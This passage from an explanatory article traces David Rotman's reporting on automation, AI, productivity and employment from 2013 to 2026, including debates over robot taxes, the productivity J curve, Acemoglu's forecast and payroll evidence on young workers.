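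The rebuttal is more relevant to Brynjolfsson and McAfee, though the charge of fallacy does not quite fit them either. They claimed that old jobs were disappearing faster than new ones appeared, not that the amount of work is fixed, and Brynjolfsson told Rotman he was not ready to conclude that growth and employment had separated for good. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *ITIF Debate* (2013), McAfee argued in a debate with Atkinson that September that technology was partly responsible for the decline in jobs, a much weaker claim than the one in Rotman's title.

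Autor also rejected the fallacy. He and the economist David Dorn called it "demonstrably false" in a *New York Times* article that August, which Walker (2013) quoted in *Here's my letter to the David Autor and David Dorn*. So a person can accept Atkinson's premise and still worry, as Autor did, about what happens to middle-class work.

Atkinson was also inconsistent about how strong his argument was. Miller and Atkinson promised to explain how higher productivity leads to more jobs, but in the same month Atkinson (2013) wrote in *Robots Are Not the Enemy* that there is "no logical relationship between job growth and productivity". If there is none, higher productivity need not create jobs or destroy them. His claim about the future is weaker still, because two centuries of recovery are good evidence but cannot prove that every later technology will have the same effect. Katz used much the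 same history but left the question open.

Miller and Atkinson's better argument, which they mentioned only briefly, was that productivity growth was slowing. If machines were replacing workers unusually fast, output per worker should have been rising unusually fast. This was close to Autor's objection, and later data could test it.

The economist Timothy Taylor criticized the article more carefully on his blog, Conversable Economist, within weeks of its publication. He noted that 2000 was a misleading starting point because the economy was then in the dot-com bubble, while in 2013 it was still recovering from its worst slump since the Great Depression. Earlier employment growth had also depended on the baby boomers and large numbers of women entering paid work, and both trends had eased. Taylor thought it premature to forecast a shortage of jobs, given that unemployment had been below 6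 percent from 2004 to 2007. Like Autor, he found it plausible that technology, together with globalization, was changing what different workers earned.

### Employment and productivity from 2013 to 2019

American employment recovered strongly after the article appeared. Taylor cited Bureau of Labor Statistics figures of 132.6 million jobs in December 2000 and 135.6 million in May 2013, an increase of about 2 percent in more than 12 years. By December 2019 the bureau counted about 152 million, 12 percent more than in May 2013. Unemployment fell from 7.5 percent to about 3.5 percent over the same period. Median household income, adjusted for inflation, also recovered and reached a record in 2019, according to the Census Bureau.

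Productivity grew slowly, contrary to what Brynjolfsson and McAfee expected. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew only a little over 1 percent a year between 2013 and 2019, or roughly 8 percent in total. Employment therefore grew faster than productivity. Autor's suggestion that a sluggish economy was holding back employment fits these years much better than the idea that computers were eliminating jobs faster than the economy could create them.

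The recession explains most of the shortfall in jobs that Rotman wrote about, but not necessarily all of it. Among people aged 25 to 54, who are mostly too old for college and too young to retire, almost 82 percent had jobs at the peak in 2000, about 76 percent in mid-2013, and about 80 percent at the end of 2019.

Automation can also destroy jobs in particular places while national employment grows. In slides for a January 2017 talk, Brynjolfsson (2017) quoted an early estimate by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that each additional industrial robot reduced American employment by about seven workers. Their published estimate, in 2020, was about 3.3. Even at seven jobs per robot, another 100,000 robots would eliminate 700,000 jobs, less than half a percent of the 2019 total. This would be terrible for a town that depended on car factories but hard to see in national figures. In lecture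 slides, Freeman (2019) also judged the effect of robots and AI too small, compared with other economic shocks, to show up in aggregate data, and thought it too early to settle the debate.

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, said there was not even evidence of a link between automation and joblessness. In its reply to Acemoglu and Restrepo, *The zombie robot argument lurches on*, the institute pointed to slowing investment in equipment and software, and found that the mix of occupations had changed more slowly since 2000 than in any period since 1940. It agreed with Atkinson about robots but wanted very different policies, including stronger collective bargaining and labor standards to raise wages.

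### Inequality, ownership and taxes

Rotman's later articles focused less on the number of jobs and more on who would benefit from the machines. The 2013 article was the first of three. The second, "Technology and Inequality", appeared on October 21, 2014. Rotman (2014) began with Silicon Valley, where median income was $94,000, compared with about $53,000 nationally. Yet an estimated 31 percent of jobs there paid $16 an hour or less, or about $33,000 a year for full-time work. Santa Clara County's poverty rate, adjusted for the cost of living, was around 19 percent.

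The article also covered a disagreement about the cause of inequality. The French economist Thomas Piketty had just become famous for *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, a history of wealth and inequality. In *How Technology Drives Inequality*, an excerpt from the article, Rotman contrasted Piketty's views with those of Brynjolfsson, who called technology "the main driver of the recent increases in inequality". Pontin (2014) wrote in *From the Editor*, his letter introducing the issue, that Rotman suggested rethinking education to address the problem. Katz drew the same lesson from the early 1900s.

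"Who Will Own the Robots?" followed on June 16, 2015, and added the question of ownership. It opens with Hod Lipson, a robotics researcher at Cornell who had written a program that could work out scientific laws from experimental data. Lipson had begun to worry that automation would take away people's livelihoods and cause social upheaval while making others rich. At the end, in a passage quoted in Residua's *Who Will Own the Robots?* (2015), Rotman wrote that whoever owns the capital will benefit "as robots and AI inevitably replace many jobs".

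"Inevitably" is a stronger word than Rotman had used for his own view in 2013, and the evidence had weakened since then. The subheading, copied in *Robots and the Future of Jobs* (2015), referred to "a jobs crisis", although official unemployment had fallen to 5.3 percent by June 2015. The point about ownership, however, does not depend on a shortage of jobs. Freeman, who had been skeptical in 2013, argued in IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world* that workers need to own part of the capital that replaces them to earn income from it.

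In his farewell address in early 2017, Barack Obama warned that the next economic dislocations would come from "the relentless pace of automation", as Robotics & Automation News reported in *Obama warns of divisiveness of automation technology* (2017). Rotman's "The Relentless Pace of Automation", published that February, shares the phrase and connects the economics of his earlier articles to politics. The magazine's feature on self-driving trucks, reproduced in *Self-Driving Trucks* (2017), referred readers to Rotman's article when discussing how fears about jobs were upending American politics. The country had 1.7 million trucking jobs at the time.

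Rotman's *Should we tax robots?* (MIT Technology Review, June 12, 2019) covered a debate at one of the magazine's conferences. Bill Gates had proposed a robot tax to slow automation, and the economist Lawrence Summers had called the idea "profoundly misguided". At the conference, Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, argued that the existing tax system already subsidizes robots. An American employer pays payroll taxes of 7.65 percent on most wages, or $3,825 on a salary of $50,000, and nothing comparable on a machine. Companies can also deduct the falling value of their equipment. Abbott wanted them to automate only where the machine was more efficient without a tax advantage. Ryan Avent of *The Economist* replied that the tax would do little to help and that the threat to jobs was overblown.

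The two speakers agreed that taxes should shift from labor toward capital, according to Somers, who covered the debate for MIT Sloan. Atkinson wanted the reverse, and two months before the debate he had called for a tax credit for companies that invest in robots, as Axios reported in *Experts weigh taxing robots to pay for the jobs they take* (2019).

Rotman partly sided with Abbott. He wrote that a robot tax would not solve the problem of lost jobs, but that the government should at least remove tax incentives that favor robots over people. He worried that capital was taking a growing share of national income, but admitted that nobody yet knew whether automation was the reason. Without a tax, he added, the country would have to think seriously about who will own the robots. About 70 percent of the audience voted against the tax.

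## Whether AI raises productivity and threatens jobs

In his articles on robots, Rotman had asked who would gain from automation. From 2022 he asked the same about AI and paid more attention to what companies choose to build. He began his April 2022 MIT Technology Review article "How to solve AI's inequality problem" by pointing out that digital technology was changing how people lived and worked, but in many countries productivity had grown slowly since the mid-2000s while inequality worsened.

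Part of his explanation came from "The Turing Trap", an essay by Brynjolfsson, who had moved from MIT to Stanford. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in conversation, and Brynjolfsson thought AI researchers had focused too much on imitating people ever since. An employer can do without a worker whom a machine can imitate, so the worker loses bargaining power, but the employer still needs people to work with a machine that does things no person can do.

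Acemoglu criticized "so-so" automation, which replaces people without saving much money. If a self-checkout machine does $20 worth of a cashier's work for $19, the cashier loses $20 in wages but the shop saves only $1, too little to create much work elsewhere. Rotman reported Acemoglu's estimate that automation caused 50 to 70 percent of the growth in American wage inequality between 1980 and 2016. Most of that automation came before modern AI, so the estimate is a reason to worry about AI but does not measure its effects.

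### Steering generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and started a rush into generative AI, software that produces text, images or code. Four months later, Rotman published *ChatGPT is about to revolutionize the economy*. He wrote that companies could see a chance to make money, but that the effect on workers was "far less obvious". The software might help less skilled workers do better work, or it might replace people and push down wages.

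The hopeful case had some experimental support. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, graduate students at MIT, gave several hundred professionals short writing tasks like those they did at work, and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took about 40 percent less time, and graders rated their work higher. The weaker writers improved most. Their pay may not rise as a result, because employers may pay less for competent writing once almost anyone can produce it.

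Rotman wrote two more articles on the subject in 2024. *People are worried that AI will take everyone's jobs*, in MIT Technology Review, revisited a 1938 essay in the same magazine by Karl Compton, then president of MIT. Compton called technological unemployment a myth for industry as a whole, but admitted that it could be a very serious problem in a town whose mill had closed. Rotman made much the same distinction. He called Elon Musk's prediction of a future without jobs a distraction, and said that AI companies should take responsibility for what happens to workers. He also cited a calculation by Autor and his colleagues that 60 percent of employment in 2018 was in kinds of work that did not exist before 1940. That change took nearly 80 years, however, and the figure does not show how soon new kinds of work will appear for people who lose their jobs now.

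In "How to fine-tune AI for prosperity", from August 2024, Rotman argued that AI could lead to an economic boom, but only after serious course corrections. It is difficult to find someone to make them. Companies buy whatever cuts their costs, and economists at the École normale supérieure in Paris thought that the market, left alone, favors automation over augmentation. In a paper on Europe's slow productivity growth, ENS-PSL (2026) recommended public action to steer AI development, along with training and help for small companies. Officials would still have to guess how employers will use a tool, because the same program can assist a clerk in one office and replace one in another.

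Rotman's main articles on AI cover only its economic effects, not dangers such as misuse or the loss of human control. His 2025 article on the natural gas that AI data centers burn is a partial exception.

### The productivity J curve

In December 2025 Rotman and Richard Waters, a columnist at the *Financial Times*, discussed AI and the economy in an exchange of letters titled "The State of AI: Welcome to the economic singularity". One subject was the productivity J curve, an idea that Brynjolfsson developed with the economists Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. They argued that a new general purpose technology first lowers measured productivity and later raises it, so a graph of productivity looks like a J.

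Suppose a company has 100 employees who together produce $10 million of goods a year. It assigns ten of them to spend a year reorganizing its records and training their colleagues to use AI. That year the company sells $9 million of goods for the same hours of work, and its measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The ten employees have built something valuable, but economic statistics mostly do not count it as output. When they return to their usual work and the company sells $11 million, measured productivity rises by 22 percent. Electricity followed roughly this course. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1890s, but the large gains came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings around the motors.

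Rotman's counterexample was the slow productivity growth of the smartphone years, which he had pointed out in 2019. American productivity growth fell from almost 3 percent a year in the decade before the mid-2000s to about 1.5 percent afterward. This weakens the common inference that rapid adoption of AI must lead to a boom, but it does not refute the J curve, since Brynjolfsson and his coauthors never claimed that every popular product is a general purpose technology. The J curve is hard to test, because supporters can always say the upturn is still to come. Brynjolfsson did accept a deadline when he bet Robert Gordon $400 that American productivity growth would average more than 1.8 percent a year from 2020 through 2029.

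Recent figures support Brynjolfsson's view. According to TD Economics, the research arm of a Canadian bank, American business productivity grew 2.6 percent a year over two recent years, compared with 1 percent in the decade before the pandemic. AI's role is less clear. Companies surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta estimated that AI had raised their productivity by 1.8 percent in 2025, and by less when measured against revenue (cited in Columbia SIPA, 2026). Peter Krass, writing for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, cited a larger 2026 survey in which eight in ten senior executives had seen no effect.

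### Acemoglu's forecast

Acemoglu has made the best-known low forecast. In August 2024, two weeks before Rotman's article on prosperity, Acemoglu (2024), in *Markets have overestimated AI-driven productivity gains, says MIT economist*, put his case to business readers. The calculation behind it is in his paper "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI", and it is short enough to follow in full:

productivity gain = *s* × *p* × *c* × *L*

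Here *s* is the share of the economy's work that AI could do or assist, and *p* is the part of that work for which using AI will be profitable within ten years. *c* is the saving in labor costs where companies use AI, and *L* is labor's share of the total cost of the work. Acemoglu took 19.9 percent for *s* and 23 percent for *p*, so AI would affect about 4.6 percent of all work. For *c* he used 27 percent, the average of Noy and Zhang's 40 percent and the 14 percent that Brynjolfsson and two colleagues had found among customer service agents. With *L* at 53.5 percent, AI would cut the total cost of the affected work by about 14.4 percent. Across all work, that is a saving of 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.07 percent a year. He then lowered the estimate to 0.53 percent, because the experiments had tested easy tasks and AI would help less with hard ones.

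The French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times as much. The right-hand column below is an illustration with round numbers, not their calculation, but its result is close to theirs.

| Assumption | Acemoglu | Higher example |
|---|---|---|
| Work that AI could do or assist (*s*) | 19.9% | 60% |
| Part of it where AI pays within ten years (*p*) | 23% | 50% |
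| Saving in labor costs (*c*) | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of costs (*L*) | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.4% |

The higher figure for *s* triples the forecast. The change in *p* roughly doubles it again, and the change in *c* raises it by another half. So the disagreement is mostly about how much work AI can do and how soon companies will find it worth using, and much less about how well it performs where they already use it.

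Acemoglu's 23 percent now looks too low. It came from a study of computer vision by a group that included Neil Thompson, the MIT researcher Rotman consulted about Moore's Law. The group assumed that an employer would often have to pay for a system built for one narrow job, such as checking ingredients in a bakery. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can do thousands of different jobs, so its developer can spread the cost over millions of customers. The estimate of *s* dates from 2023, and AI can do far more now. Acemoglu did not expect faster scientific discovery to matter much within ten years, so he left it out. Since 2019, Rotman had seen it as AI's greatest economic promise.

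Acemoglu, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, still held this view in June 2026. He told Fortune (2026) that very large productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. In his formula, *s* would have to be much closer to 100 percent.

### The "95 percent" study

Rotman and Waters both cited an MIT finding that 95 percent of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. It comes from *The GenAI Divide: State of AI in Business 2025*, by MIT's NANDA project. According to HR Reporter's *GenAI adoption yields little ROI for workplaces*, the NANDA researchers reviewed more than 300 public AI initiatives, interviewed people at 52 organizations, and surveyed about 150 business leaders at four conferences.

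Tim Sanders, a business commentator, objected that the sample was nowhere near representative. The researchers didn't report how senior the interviewees were or whether they had access to their companies' finances. He also pointed out that NANDA exists to build infrastructure for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, so it had an interest in finding that existing products fall short.

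The 95 percent figure refers to AI systems built for a particular business task, not to chatbots. About 60 percent of the organizations had looked into such systems, 20 percent had tried one, and 5 percent had put one into regular use with a marked effect on productivity or profit. The 95 percent therefore includes many organizations that never tried one. Among those that did, one in four succeeded. The researchers also found that employees at more than 90 percent of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, whether or not their employer had bought any. Any time they save this way is not counted in the company's recorded return on AI.

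Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, told HR Reporter that people should expect slow early results from a general purpose technology. The NANDA report fits this view, but it also fits the view that most business AI is not very useful.

### Rotman's reading of the labor data in 2026

By the spring of 2026, technology companies were announcing layoffs and many people were predicting the end of office work. In *A reality check on the AI jobs hysteria*, published in MIT Technology Review on May 26, Rotman asked whether AI had begun to "devour white-collar work" and answered, in short, that it had not.

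He had three main pieces of evidence. Unemployment was lower in the occupations where AI could do or assist the most work than in those where it could do or assist less. Workers were not moving in large numbers from threatened occupations to supposedly safer ones, such as manual work. Only one company in five was using AI in any business function, according to the Census Bureau. Erika McEntarfer, who ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics until President Trump fired her, told him that AI was unlikely to transform labor markets until it had transformed businesses.

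The unemployment comparison is the weakest of these. Jobs with high AI exposure are mostly office jobs for educated people, who usually have lower unemployment, so the change over time matters more than the level. The bureau also classifies unemployed people by their last job, so the comparison leaves out graduates looking for their first job, who are the people most likely to be struggling.

The evidence on occupations is stronger, and other researchers had found the same thing. A team from the Budget Lab at Yale and Brookings tracked the mix of occupations for 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found it broadly stable. If AI had been automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people in the most threatened occupations should have fallen.

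Low business adoption explains why the effects have been small, but they may not stay small as adoption grows. Business adoption figures also understate how many people use AI. David Deming, a Harvard economist, has surveyed several thousand people every three months since 2024 and found that a little over 40 percent of workers use generative AI. Workers adopted it somewhat faster than they did the personal computer and the internet. Deming found some productivity gains, but none large enough to transform the economy.

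Rotman acknowledged that the job market was weak. Unemployment among recent graduates was about 5.6 percent, well above the rate for all workers, and companies were hiring very few people. He thought AI was contributing to the trouble in software development and a few other fields, but that nobody knew how much. But economists at the Federal Reserve Board had found that even programmer employment was still growing, though about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than before ChatGPT. Wages in sectors with high AI exposure had risen relatively fast.

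Toward the end of the MIT Technology Review article, Rotman revisited his 2013 article on technology and jobs, along with two statements from 2016. The White House had warned that automated vehicles could eliminate 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said that people should stop training radiologists. Rotman wrote that none of these predictions had come true and that there were now more radiologists than ever. He described the 2013 article as being about technologies "beginning to threaten white-collar work", a much milder description than its headline.

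### The payroll evidence on young workers

The strongest evidence against a simple "no" comes from Brynjolfsson and his Stanford colleagues Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. Rotman gave it a large part of his article. They used records from ADP, the world's largest payroll company, which are detailed enough to separate workers by age and occupation. In the first version of their paper, which Noah Smith quoted in Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again*, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6 percent between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older workers in those occupations rose by 6 to 9 percent.

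Rotman cited a later figure, a 16 percent decline, without explaining that it was relative. If 100 jobs with high exposure shrink to 94 while 100 with low exposure grow to 112, the first group has fallen by 16 percent relative to the second (94 / 112 ≈ 0.84), although it has lost only six jobs. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues made the comparison within companies, so a company doing badly overall would not produce the result by itself.

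They also found that the losses were in jobs where people mainly used AI to automate tasks. Employment of young workers grew faster than average in jobs where people mainly used it to augment their work. Rotman had been writing about this distinction since 2022. One possible explanation is that new graduates mostly offer knowledge from books and courses, which AI can imitate, while older workers have experience that it cannot easily copy.

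Iscenko and Millet, two economists at Google, disputed the cause in a 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. They argued that openings in occupations with high AI exposure began to fall in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, when the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues conceded that other factors probably contributed to the early declines, but said they still found a significant effect of AI from 2024 onward after controlling for these factors. The later date is more believable because few employers could have reorganized their work around ChatGPT within weeks of its release.

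The problem persists in newer data. In an update that Fortune (2026) reported in June, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 was shrinking by 3.8 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and growing by 2 percent in the least exposed. The decline had also sped up, from 2.8 percent in the year to April 2024 to more than 4 percent a year since, though a temporary shock from interest rates should have faded by then. Employment was also falling among workers aged 31 to 34, by 1.7 percent a year, but rising among those aged 35 to 40. The losses among workers in their early thirties do not fit the explanation about experience neatly, because a 32-year-old programmer may have worked for ten years. Other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where McEntarfer is now a fellow.

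These findings are compatible with Rotman's national figures because the group is small. If 2.5 million people aged 22 to 25 work in the most exposed occupations, a loss of 16 percent is 400,000 jobs, about a quarter of a percent of American employment. Rotman was right that AI had not yet had a large effect on the labor market as a whole, though it probably had a large effect on young people who had trained as programmers.

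### How much time there is to prepare

Rotman's "no" was about the data up to early 2026. He wrote that the statistics did not rule out a sudden upheaval and that nobody knew whether this time would be different. Chandar told him that the losses might spread to older workers and other occupations, or might level off and disappear. Brynjolfsson, whose warnings about jobs Rotman had reported in 2013, now expected perhaps the best productivity growth of his lifetime.

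But Rotman did make one cautious forecast, that if McEntarfer and other labor economists were correct, there was probably time to design policies for the transition, especially retraining. McEntarfer thought the most important question was how fast the change would come, and said "we'll know by watching the data". Rotman's own example suggests otherwise, because researchers needed years to understand from the data what had happened when Chinese imports devastated manufacturing towns in the 2000s. Brynjolfsson complained to Rotman that the country was spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI and less than 1 percent of that on studying its effects.

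AI has also improved quickly since the article appeared. By December 2026 the strongest models could often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Past technologies spread slowly partly because companies had to rebuild their work around them, and AI might spread faster if it can do more of that rebuilding itself. So far it has not spread enough to show up in national employment. In November 2026 Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* still suggested that AI would take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves. Jed Kolko, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, had warned Rotman that even this could be painful, because employers may redefine a job so that it pays less or means less to the worker.
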